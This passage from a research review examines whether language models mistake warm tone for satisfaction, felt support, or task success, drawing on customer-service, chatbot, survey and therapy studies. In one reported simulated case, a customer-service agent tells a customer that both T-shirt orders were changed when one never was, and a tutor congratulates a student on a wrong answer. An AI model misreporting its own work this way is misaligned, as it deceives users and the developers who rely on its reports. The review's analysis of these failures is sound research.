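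The models also overused embarrassment, which has nothing to do with solved problems. GPT-5.5 identified 95.2% of the embarrassment scenes, but only 71.2% of its embarrassment labels were right. So the models may overuse certain labels when several fit. To separate these explanations, researchers could mark which scenes contain an earlier threat and let the models choose more than one emotion. If the models still added relief to scenes with no threat, a resolution shortcut would be much more likely.

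### Polite words and hidden discontent

*Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 51,823 Chinese texts, each labelled for the feeling it expresses on the surface and the feeling it implies. In one example, someone writes in a chat about a work project, "Fine, keep following this plan. I won't comment on the result." The wording is calm, even cooperative, but the writer evidently expects the plan to fail.

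Each of these feelings can be positive, neutral or negative, which gives nine combinations. A customer-service apology that wishes the customer a nice day has positive wording but usually little feeling behind it. A friend who says "You little pig, you finally learned to take an exam seriously" sounds rude but is being affectionate. Neutral wording with a negative meaning, as in the comment about the plan, makes up 22.3% of the collection, and positive wording with a negative meaning makes up 10.9%. These shares don't apply to ordinary conversation, because the sources were chosen for having a lot of sarcasm and conflict.

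When six models had to name the combination directly, the best, DeepSeek V4-Flash, was right 49.2% of the time. The two smallest scored 20.3% and 18.0%, lower than they would have scored by always answering "neutral wording, negative meaning". Accuracy for each combination isn't available, so these results don't show whether the models took polite wording at face value or made some other mistake.

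In a separate check, the researchers took 1,500 texts on which two models had disagreed and had a GPT model choose between the two answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The GPT model's choice changed with the order or contradicted a human reviewer in 62% of the texts with neutral wording and a negative meaning. The rate would be lower in an ordinary sample, which would also include texts on which the two models agreed.

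People also find such texts difficult. When three experts relabelled 300 texts, their average kappa for the nine combinations was 0.55, only moderate agreement. The most common disagreement, about a fifth of the total, was over whether neutral wording hid discontent or willing acceptance. For example, "fine" on its own could mean either, though "Fine, keep following this plan" is clear enough.

The benchmark may also miss some of the errors it should detect, because models produced its reference labels. Two models, one of them DeepSeek V4-Flash, labelled 60,000 candidate texts, and the researchers accepted the 20,000 labels on which both agreed. If both models took a polite complaint at face value, their error became the reference label. Experts checked 100 of the accepted labels and found 92 acceptable. Most of the mistakes were in strongly sarcastic texts and texts that meant the opposite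 of what they said.

Agreement between models gives limited protection against this. In the vote on Arabic tweets, the three models' verdict was wrong on 7.8% of the tweets where they all agreed and 39.7% of those where they split. But they agreed so often that 99 of the 153 errors were unanimous.

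## Service and therapy conversations: tone, solved problems and the person's own view

Many labels in stance and emotion datasets come from outsiders who only read the text. After a support chat or counselling session, the customer or client can rate it, so researchers can compare a model's judgement with that person's own view. Service conversations also leave records of whether a refund went through or an order changed.

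### Sam's refund

In an invented example, a rail company charges Sam twice for one ticket. He contacts support and stays polite throughout. The agent returns the money, but only after Sam has explained the problem three times, and Sam leaves the chat annoyed. The agent also never checks Sam's identity, which the company requires before any refund.

Sam was polite and got his money back, but he was dissatisfied, and the agent did the task incorrectly. These four things can combine in other ways. If the company's rules had forbidden a refund, an agent that refused would have done the task correctly and left Sam's problem unsolved. He might even have been satisfied with a quick, honest refusal.

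Judging Sam's satisfaction only from his politeness or only from the refund would be a sentiment shortcut. Both are fair evidence of satisfaction but poor evidence of whether the agent followed the rules, because Sam can't see most of what the agent did.

### Polite customers and low ratings

Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analysed 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose software labelled the conversations, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. Using a separate prompt for each task, GPT-5.4 judged the tone of the customer's messages, estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and identified whether the customer had reported a specific problem.

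The tone and satisfaction labels differed in 44% of conversations. In nearly all of these, GPT-5.4 labeled the customer satisfied but their tone not positive. Both labels came from GPT-5.4, so the 44% figure doesn't show how often either was wrong.

| Tone | Predicted satisfaction of 4 | Predicted satisfaction of 5 | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16,718 | 8,031 | 35.1% |
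| Negative | 3,308 | 2,658 | 8.5% |

Tone and predicted satisfaction may not conflict in the neutral conversations, since a satisfied customer may well write in a neutral tone. They clearly conflict only in the 8.5% with a negative tone.

By subtraction, fewer than 1% of conversations combined a positive tone with low predicted satisfaction. Friendly customers may almost always have been satisfied, or GPT-5.4 may have taken friendliness as proof of satisfaction, which would make its tone and satisfaction labels agree whether or not the customers were satisfied.

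The customers' own ratings are a better standard, but only 3,911 customers (5.55%) left one. Predicted satisfaction correlated with these ratings at 0.47 and tone at 0.36. Some of that advantage may come from its finer scale, because tone had only three levels. When the model predicted low satisfaction, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 29% for a negative tone. Each method found only about 30% of the 355 customers who gave a rating of 3 or less.

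GPT-5.4 evidently used more than the broad tone to judge satisfaction. Among neutral conversations, customers it labeled satisfied gave an average rating of 4.3, while those it labeled dissatisfied and who had reported a problem gave an average of 3.3.

One of the model's errors involved a customer whose donation had gone through twice and who had sent proof but received no refund. The tone was neutral and the model predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around". Potteiger argues that the model mistook polite cooperation for mild satisfaction. That is plausible, although some of the bluntest complaints in the study seem to come from comments customers left with their ratings, after the conversation the model read.

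The study can't show whether solved problems misled the model, because GPT-5.4 recorded whether a customer reported a problem but not whether anyone fixed it. It does show that reporting a problem is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. In 62% of conversations, the customer reported a problem and the model classified them as satisfied. Those who left a rating gave an average of 4.65, slightly higher than the 4.57 from satisfied customers who had reported no problem.

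### The unchanged T-shirt order

Developers often compare customer-service agents by having one language model play the customer and another score the conversation. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect what the agent accomplished. The Amazon researchers ran 25 versions of an agent, built on models from six companies, through simulated shop and airline tasks. A mostly automatic check compared the final state of the database with the one a correct agent would have produced.

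LLM judges then scored the conversations in two ways. The satisfaction judge saw only the messages between the customer and the agent, and estimated how the chat would have felt to an ordinary shopper. The policy-aware judge also saw the task and the agent's actions, and was instructed to put company rules and task completion first. Three people rated how a separate sample of 150 conversations felt, without seeing the agent's actions.

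The researchers used AUC, the area under the curve, to measure how well each score separated successful conversations from failed ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Rater | Failure rate, conversations rated satisfying | Failure rate, all conversations | AUC |
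|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction judge | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Policy-aware judge | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

Neither the satisfaction judge nor the people did better than guessing, although the 57.5% figure is based on only 40 conversations (23 of 40), so the true figure could easily be 45% or 70%. It is also not a failure rate for real customer service, because the researchers deliberately included many failures in the sample.

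In one conversation, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a small purple V-neck. The agent said both changes had gone through, and the customer left happy. The satisfaction judge gave the conversation 7 out of 7 and human raters gave it 5.5, but one of the orders had never changed. Nothing in the chat contradicted the agent's report, so anyone who read only the chat could not have detected the failure.

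Even a judge with access to the agent's actions may not notice. The policy-aware judge also gave this conversation a 7, probably because 12 of the agent's 13 actions were correct.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it can see rather than on how capable the model is. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two judges also had different instructions. A judge that saw every action but still had to rate how the chat felt might have scored the T-shirt conversation just as highly.

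The researchers had asked the satisfaction judge how the conversation felt, and "very good" was a reasonable answer, so the judge didn't necessarily take a sentiment shortcut. A developer who uses that answer to decide whether the agent works is making a mistake, similar to asking for "sentiment" when one wants an opinion, as in Burnham's study of political tweets.

These results also don't show that real customers' satisfaction is unrelated to success. A real customer who was pleased with the conversation would change their mind when the wrong shirt arrived. The customers here were simulated, and the human raters were onlookers whose instructions warned them that an agent "can feel great yet not actually solve your problem".

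Satisfaction scores were more useful for comparing whole agents, but still not reliable. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.7 out of 7 for satisfaction and completed 35% of its tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 6 and completed more than 80%. But one version of Qwen3-32B averaged 5.6 and completed 37%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same satisfaction score and completed 75%.

The customer's manner also affected the scores. The researchers gave the simulated customers different personalities, which changed their tone, patience and cooperativeness but not the facts of their requests. Agents completed 38% of tasks for both anxious customers and sceptical hagglers, yet the satisfaction judge's scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. The two groups may feel differently about the same service, so the gap isn't necessarily an error in judging satisfaction. But the scores would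 badly mislead a developer who treated them as a success rate.

### "5 more"

Chatbot users often give no sign that an answer has let them down. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was clearly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. A company that looked only for complaints or negative sentiment would miss most of these failures.

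The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the whole collection, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain about the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages, and these models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but these were also single-message conversations.

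An invisible failure is also different from hidden dissatisfaction, because the user may be satisfied, like the customer with the unchanged T-shirt order. In one common type, the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. The labels came from a model, not the users, so we can't tell from them how many people were quietly annoyed.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect from a user's next message that the previous reply had dissatisfied them. It used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed such a reply.

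Each method's score is its average precision, roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the reply the user was reacting to. The best method, a small model trained on the task, scored 33.2% using the user's current and previous messages but not the reply.

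GPT-5.1 did worse with more context. In one example, a user asked about a search feature and then sent a line of code unrelated to ChatGPT's answer. The user wasn't dissatisfied, but GPT-5.1 flagged the message as dissatisfaction only when it could see ChatGPT's answer, perhaps because it mistook the change of subject for annoyance.

Some dissatisfied messages show almost no sign of dissatisfaction. One user who was asking for unusual uses for a brick typed "10 more", received ten, and then typed "5 more". The user had marked the reply with the ten uses as dissatisfying, but most readers would take "5 more" for enthusiasm. The dataset is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so the exact scores are uncertain. Even so, they give little reason to think that models can reliably detect dissatisfaction that users don't express.

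### What baseball fans write

In a chat, a user may never mention how they feel. A survey asks directly, but the written answer can still be a poor guide to the rating. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), another study from Dimension Labs, tested how well GPT models could predict baseball fans' ratings of a game, from 0 to 10, from their written comments in 9,961 surveys. The best combination of model and prompt came within one point of the fan's rating 69% of the time.

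When this version's prediction was off by two points or more, it was too low in 86% of cases. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and their team had won, then described a very unpleasant experience with a vendor. The fan gave the day an 8, but the model predicted a 4. Another fan complained sarcastically about the long food queues but gave a 10, and the model predicted a 3.

A model that took positive words as proof of a good time would usually err by predicting too high a rating. This happened occasionally. For example, the model predicted a 9 for a fan who "loved the game" but was angry about free tickets that never came, and the fan gave a 1. The more common errors, predictions that were too low, fit a model that gives too much weight to negative wording. They could also arise without any shortcut, because people often write about what went wrong even when they enjoyed the day.

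Hong and colleagues distinguish two causes of these errors. One is the model's bias towards low scores, which better instructions can reduce. The other is information that the comment doesn't contain and a prompt can't supply, such as how much the vendor mattered to the fan compared with the win. Instructing GPT-4.1 not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily raised its rate of close predictions from 67% to 69%. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to missing information.

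The distinction is useful, but how much of the error each cause explains is less certain. When the model predicted a rating from 4 to 8, fans' actual ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher. A researcher who knew this could raise those predictions by that much without learning anything more about the fans. So some of the remaining error is bias that a correction could remove, and a small gain from one new prompt doesn't show how much. The vendor example is harder to fix because two fans could write the same comment and give different ratings.

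### Observers, therapists and clients

Therapy researchers call the working relationship between client and therapist the alliance. It includes agreement on goals and how to pursue them, as well as the personal bond. The client, the therapist or an outside observer can rate the alliance, and their ratings often differ. *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (Igra, Lavidor and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of people with severe mental health problems because these differences can affect how therapy goes.

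Averages can hide the disagreement. In *Therapeutic Alliance*, a study of adolescents and their therapists, the two groups gave similar ratings on average, but the correlations between an adolescent's rating and the therapist's were only 0.09 to 0.24. Therapists' ratings were therefore a poor guide to which patients felt the alliance was strong. *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy* reports a higher correlation, 0.52, for people treated for borderline personality disorder.

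Observers can also miss the client's view. *A Systematic Review of Therapeutic Process Factors in Mental Health Treatment*, which covers autistic young people, describes one study in which observers' ratings agreed strongly with therapists' ratings and another in which observers' ratings didn't agree with the young people's.

Researchers often test models by comparing their ratings with those of observers. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had models rate the bond between client and therapist from transcripts. The scores agreed well with those of trained psychology students (intraclass correlation 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). No client rated the bond, so the result shows that a model can rate a transcript much as a trained student does, though both may have mistaken a client's courtesy for trust.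 In the customer-service study, LLM judges' ratings also closely matched people's satisfaction ratings, but neither set of ratings identified the failed tasks.

### The client who fell asleep

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clients' own ratings as the standard in *CARE*. Their dataset covers 793 text-based counselling sessions with 82 clients on a Chinese platform. After each session, clients answered twelve questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about goals, tasks and their bond with the counsellor. The researchers trained CARE, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these answers and explain them. They also tested general models without further training.

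| Correlation with clients' ratings | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These results don't show that the models understood the clients better than the counsellors did, because the counsellors filled in their own version of the questionnaire, about the relationship as they saw it, while the models had to answer as the client. CARE's figures are also probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the best version of each trained model using the same clients they then used to report its results. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had no such advantage and still did fairly well, though both are now old.

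One of CARE's worst errors looks very much like a sentiment shortcut. The counsellor opened a session by asking whether the client was online. Ten minutes later the client replied, "Sorry, I fell asleep", and thanked the counsellor for waiting. The counsellor later had to ask again whether the client was still there. CARE predicted a bond score of 4.25, citing the counsellor's patience and the client's "Sorry" and "Thanks" as signs of mutual respect, but the client's own score was 1.25.

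Li and colleagues argue that CARE relied on the polite words and ignored the client's behaviour, since arriving late and leaving early suggest weak engagement. CARE's explanation supports this argument, because it mentions the sleeping client only to praise the counsellor's patience. But exhaustion is common among people who seek counselling, and falling asleep doesn't show that someone feels no bond. A careful reader would probably have given a lower score than CARE, with less confidence, but would not have guessed 1.25.

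In another session, the client said that after some time in counselling they were "feeling a bit better now". CARE predicted 4 for the questions about tasks, but the client gave 1. Feeling better is partly a resolution cue, but it is also good evidence that counselling is helping, which is close to what those questions measure. The signs that it wasn't helping were short answers such as "I guess so" later in the session. Li and colleagues picked both sessions because CARE's predictions were far off, so we can't tell from them how often courtesy or improvement causes errors.

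*Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (Shi, Balazia and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with people. Interviewers estimated how patients with depression had experienced a conversation, including whether the patient felt better and had found it helpful. Across 106 conversations, the interviewers' estimates correlated with the patients' own answers at 0.365. The best model that used only the transcript reached 0.286, and averaging an interviewer's estimate with a model's raised the correlation to 0.403.

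The gain is small, but it suggests that the transcript and the interviewer's impression each contain something the other lacks. The interviewers talked to the patients by video, so they saw expressions and heard tones of voice that a transcript leaves out. The models were simple predictors trained on numerical summaries of the text, and a current language model might get more from the same words.

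### Evidence that a better reader could use

When a model's estimate differs from the person's own rating, the model may have misread the evidence, or the text may not have contained the evidence. A maths-tutoring conversation in the *GAUGE* study is a clear case of misreading, because the chat contained everything needed to find the tutor's mistake. A student had to work out how many passes eleven players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly found that one player makes 30 passes, but then gave a total of 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the student. A person rated the conversation 10 out of 10 and the satisfaction judge gave it 7 out of 7, but the policy-aware judge gave it 1.

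In the T-shirt conversation, a developer could supply the evidence from the database, but there may be no such record for the user who typed "5 more". Saito and colleagues found very similar messages in their collection that some users had marked as following a bad reply and others had not, so no reader can classify all of them correctly from the messages alone.

Even when a chat doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied, a model can give a better or worse estimate. Suppose ten customers have nearly identical chats that end with "ok, thanks", and seven of them are satisfied. The best guess is "satisfied" every time, which will be wrong for three of them. A model that reports a 70% chance of satisfaction has used the evidence well, while one that reports 99% because the customers said thanks is overconfident, even though both guess "satisfied" all ten times.

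Among rated support conversations for which GPT-5.4 predicted a 4, about 20% of customers gave a 3 or less. A company that assumes a predicted 4 means a satisfied customer will overlook these people. If it instead treats a predicted 4 as about a one-in-five risk of a lower rating, it can decide whether to ask some of the customers with that score how things went.

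## What training data and model internals explain

Nobody has yet traced a model's mistake about felt support or customer satisfaction to its cause. The model may have learned from its training texts that kind words and contented people tend to go together. It may represent several kinds of goodness so similarly that one affects its judgement of another. Later training on human preferences may also have taught it to favour agreeable conclusions. Or judging by tone may often be a sensible guess, in which case there is less to explain.

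### Actors' names in film reviews

A model can learn a misleading cue from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. These names appeared in 0.3% of roughly 25,000 reviews. They then put each name into new reviews and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same reviews with the original names.

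| | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average, while one associated with the correct label raised it. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing a name associated with the wrong label.

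These names were perfectly reliable in training, whereas tone never is. In another version, one in five of the reviews with a planted name broke the pattern, and each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews. A misleading name still lowered performance by about 4 points. Warmth was equally reliable in the invented collection of 200 conversations. Warmth is also much more common in ordinary text than any one actor's name, so a model has many more chances to learn from it.

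To find the parts of GPT-2 that carried the cue, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with a planted name and again with a neutral name. They then copied one component's activity from one run into the other and checked whether the prediction changed. The first layer after the input mattered, apparently because it retrieved what the model had learned about the name. In the later layers, a few attention heads, which move information between words, then used this information to push the prediction towards one label. The researchers conclude that these heads in effect determined the label before the model had taken the whole review into account.

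With these heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the model had another way to judge reviews, which the misleading names had been overriding.

The experiment concerns how names affect a model's judgment of sentiment, not how sentiment affects its judgment of other things. Finding a few components that carry only the misleading part of tone would probably be harder, because warmth runs through a whole conversation rather than one or two words and is sometimes fair evidence.

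### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

A model might also confuse tone with another concept because it represents both as versions of "good". *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers wrote descriptions of 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, each with four levels of grammatical error. In another set, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at four price levels, such as a nurse's watch that was either a $25 Casio or something far more expensive.

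The models rated every sentence for morality and for either grammar or economic value. The researchers measured the correlation between the two ratings, which should be close to zero. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05.

Sentences about better deeds also got significantly higher ratings for grammar in 11 of the 31 models in the main comparison, and higher ratings for economic value in 19. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, kept the ratings separate. Bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected any model's moral ratings.

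Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause inside three of the smaller models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 48 good actions and subtracted its average over 48 bad ones, which gave a direction that tracks moral value. When they reversed Qwen2.5 7B's activity along this direction, the correlation between its ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings also became more accurate.

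So moral information was interfering with the other judgements. But the intervention is crude. Removing the moral direction didn't work reliably, and the researchers don't know why reversing it worked better.

Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and crimes unpleasant, so these results could have come from valence, or how pleasant a scene is. To check, the researchers wrote morally neutral scenes ranging from the first warm day after a long winter to a dead rat behind a cupboard. Across the affected models and tasks, the average correlation with the grammar and economic ratings was 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.48 for morality. Only one of the 11 models gave significantly better grammar ratings to pleasant scenes. This counts against valence as the general explanation.

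In 8 of the 19 models, more pleasant scenes got significantly higher economic ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between pleasantness and economic ratings was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. This comes close to a pure sentiment shortcut, because a pleasant morning doesn't affect the price of a watch.

The researchers also wrote scenes in which pleasantness and morality conflict. In one, a market trader has a wonderful day and keeps an old man's accidental overpayment. In another, the trader sells almost nothing but runs after the old man to return the money. They report results only for Qwen2.5 7B, using Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of how pleasant each scene was. After they accounted for pleasantness, Qwen's moral ratings still correlated with its ratings of grammar (0.30) and economic value (0.46).

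An obvious reason for such overlap is that people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains alike. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that three dimensions captured 40–55% of the variation in 28 features of words, one of which ran roughly from good to bad. Shifting a word along one feature also shifted it along others, in proportion to how closely the features aligned.

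People's associations between words have a similar structure, yet people didn't rate sentences about crimes as less grammatical. A shared sense of "good" therefore doesn't have to produce errors. In Dana's case, kind friends, a recovered file and feeling supported are all good things, and a model that separates them poorly could easily infer that Dana felt supported from the other two. Nobody has tested whether that happens.

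### Feeling without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested whether models detect feeling even when a text contains no emotion words such as "love". The test used 96 short emotional scenes and another 96 on the same topics with no emotional content. One of the emotional scenes describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photo beside a small urn.

Keeman trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999 in every model. They could do this using activity from the early layers.

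To test whether a probe was detecting emotion or just vividness, Keeman wrote 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. The probe gave the neutral scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. Distinguishing eight emotions was harder, especially for the smallest models, but the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99.

A "sentiment" cue can therefore come from the events a text describes, not just its vocabulary. If a researcher replaces the hearts in Dana's chat with plain wording, a model may still detect that her friends supported her and that the evening ended well. The edit would test the effect of the hearts but leave much of the emotional content in place.

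One psychologist wrote all the scenes, and no panel of readers checked them. The main test compared emotional scenes with neutral ones, not positive with negative, and none of the scenes varied whether someone solved a problem. A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it when asked about something else.

Keeman also switched off single layers while the models named the emotions. In one of the smallest models, switching off one attention layer cut accuracy on the scenes without emotion words by 91.7%. In the larger models, no single layer was nearly as important. If the larger models also spread their processing of tone across many layers, switching off a few components, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with the actors' names, is unlikely to remove a sentiment shortcut.

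### Training on what people prefer

Most chatbots go through a further stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people prefer agreeable answers, the chatbot might learn to interpret things favourably, and might do the same when judging how someone else felt.

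*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models scored positive words higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. But the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", so positive words were better answers.

Evidence from people's actual choices is weaker. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred answers were slightly more often joyful or loving and rejected ones slightly more often angry, but sentiment alone barely distinguished the two groups. The actors' names show that a rare cue can dominate a model's judgments when it is perfectly reliable. Tone was common in these preference data but almost uninformative, so depending on it would do little to help a reward model predict which answers people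 prefer.

Another way to test the idea is to look at base models, which haven't yet had this further training. If preference training causes the problem, they shouldn't have it. In three related cases, they did:

- Cho and colleagues found that moral value overlapped with grammar and economic value inside the base versions of all three models they compared. In Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap was about the same before and after further training, though in the other two it differed considerably.
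- Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing small sums would feel. Eight of nine trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in similar experiments rate them about equally. A base model did the same, giving about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, on a scale from −50 to 50.
- Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked models to judge the methods in research proposals. Twelve models approved 74% of the weak proposals on average. The base and further-trained versions of one Qwen3.5 model were similarly lenient.

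Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn a positive slant from ordinary language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. They treat their base-model result as preliminary because it comes from one model and slightly different prompts. The training data of recent base models may also include a lot of chatbot output, so these models could still show effects of preference training.

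None of these studies asked a model to judge how someone in a text felt, so they are only indirect evidence against preference training as the main cause. A general tendency towards agreeable conclusions also does not easily explain some of the errors in real judgements. Models overestimated distress in many Reddit posts, underestimated how much baseball fans had enjoyed their day, and mostly preferred neutral answers to cheerful ones.

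Researchers could test the preference-training account directly by training two copies of the same base model on human preferences, with tone balanced between preferred and rejected answers for only one copy. Both copies would then judge warm conversations in which the person had not felt supported. I know of no such experiment, so the account remains a conjecture.

### When following the tone is reasonable

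Someone could object that relying on tone is often not a reasoning error. If a chat contains little evidence of how Dana felt, a careful reader would also rely on its warm tone and would sometimes be wrong.

The invented collection of 200 conversations shows what reasonable use of tone looks like. Half of the people felt supported, and a warm conversation was four times as common among them as among the rest. A reader who knows only that a chat is warm should therefore put the odds of felt support at 4 to 1, or 80%. Further evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

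Odds of felt support = starting odds × (how strongly the tone favours it) × (how strongly the other evidence favours it)

Suppose Dana also writes, "I kept hinting that I was scared and nobody asked", and that people who don't feel supported are 50 times as likely to write this as people who do. Suppose too that, among people who felt the same way, the remark is equally likely in warm and cold chats. In a warm chat, the odds that Dana felt supported then fall to 4 ÷ 50, a probability of about 7%.

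| Estimated chance that Dana felt supported | Warm chat | Cold chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable reader, without the remark | 80% | 20% |
| Reasonable reader, with the remark | 7% | 0.5% |
| Tone-only model, with or without the remark | 80% | 20% |

Without Dana's remark, the reasonable reader and the tone-only model give identical answers, so no number of such chats could distinguish them. Testing how much tone still affects the answer when the text contains strong direct evidence would distinguish them. If a model still calls the warm chat supportive when the chat includes the remark, weak evidence can't explain the error.

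Ho and colleagues ran part of such a test by taking 100 sound research proposals and replacing their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so the model did respond to decisive evidence. With subtler flaws, it sometimes identified a problem but approved the proposal anyway. In one case, it pointed out that a proposal claiming greater efficiency included no measurements of efficiency, but still judged the proposal sound. A model could likewise mention Dana's remark but give it too little weight.

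The results of the study of moral and economic value are harder to explain as reasonable inference, because a nurse's good deed is not evidence of what her watch costs. Some models may have misunderstood the task. When the prompt defined economic value as the object's market price, the number of models with a significant correlation fell from 19 to 5. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation dropped from 0.89 to 0.01, which suggests that the model had been rating something other than price.

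Misunderstanding the concept explains less of the effect for grammar, since 6 of the 11 models still showed the effect after reading a definition. Asking the models to reason step by step removed it in all 11. Reasoning gave them no new information about the sentence, so they already had what they needed to judge the grammar but failed to use it when they answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning may not fix judgments of felt support, because the models that misjudged the teenagers' messages were already reasoning before they answered.

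The models also predicted those teenagers' scores as if the evidence were much better than it was. The most accurate predictions vary less when the evidence is poor. The predictions of belonging correlated with the real scores at 0.05, so they should have varied only a twentieth as much as those scores. They varied about half as much, ten times too widely. With so few participants, the true correlation could be as high as 0.25, but the predictions would still have varied twice as much as they should. Ding and colleagues' figures don't show how much of this excess came from affectionate messages.

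## Whether better instructions and training reduce the error

The simplest way to prevent a sentiment shortcut would be to define the concept precisely in the model's instructions. That works only if the model applies the definition, and a model with a strong prior understanding of "support" may rely on that instead.

### Definitions under the wrong labels

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the definitions they are given. They used three codebooks, which are written definitions and rules for labeling texts, covering American protests, political violence in Pakistan and statements in party platforms. In each codebook, they moved every definition to a different label, so the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that followed this codebook would label a rally "march", while a model that went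 by the familiar word would still answer "rally".

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged over ten rearrangements. The last column shows how often a random guess would match the moved definition.

| Codebook | Followed the definition | Kept the familiar label | Chose another label | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
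| Political violence (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Party platforms (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 2.0% |

Mistral followed the definitions little more often than guessing would, and slightly less often on protests. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, followed them for 24.5% of the texts on protests, the same share of those on violence, and none of those on party platforms. It kept the familiar label for about half of the texts in each collection.

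A model that keeps the familiar label when a codebook defines "march" as a rally may sensibly be assuming that the codebook is mistaken. Researchers normally narrow a familiar word instead of contradicting it, as when they use "support" to mean only support the recipient felt. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover this kind of narrowing. They also tested only open-weight models, all much less capable than the best current ones.

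Even when every label had its correct definition, much of the models' performance came from the label names. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right (precision) with the share of real cases it finds (recall), and runs from 0 to 1. With only the label names, Mistral scored 0.67 on protests and 0.45 on political violence. The full codebook left the protest score almost unchanged at 0.66 but raised the political violence score to 0.55.

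Training on thousands of human-labelled texts improved these ordinary scores but made models keep the familiar labels more often when the labels' definitions changed. This happened with both models the researchers trained, on all three codebooks. This is unsurprising, since the training texts used the labels in their usual sense.

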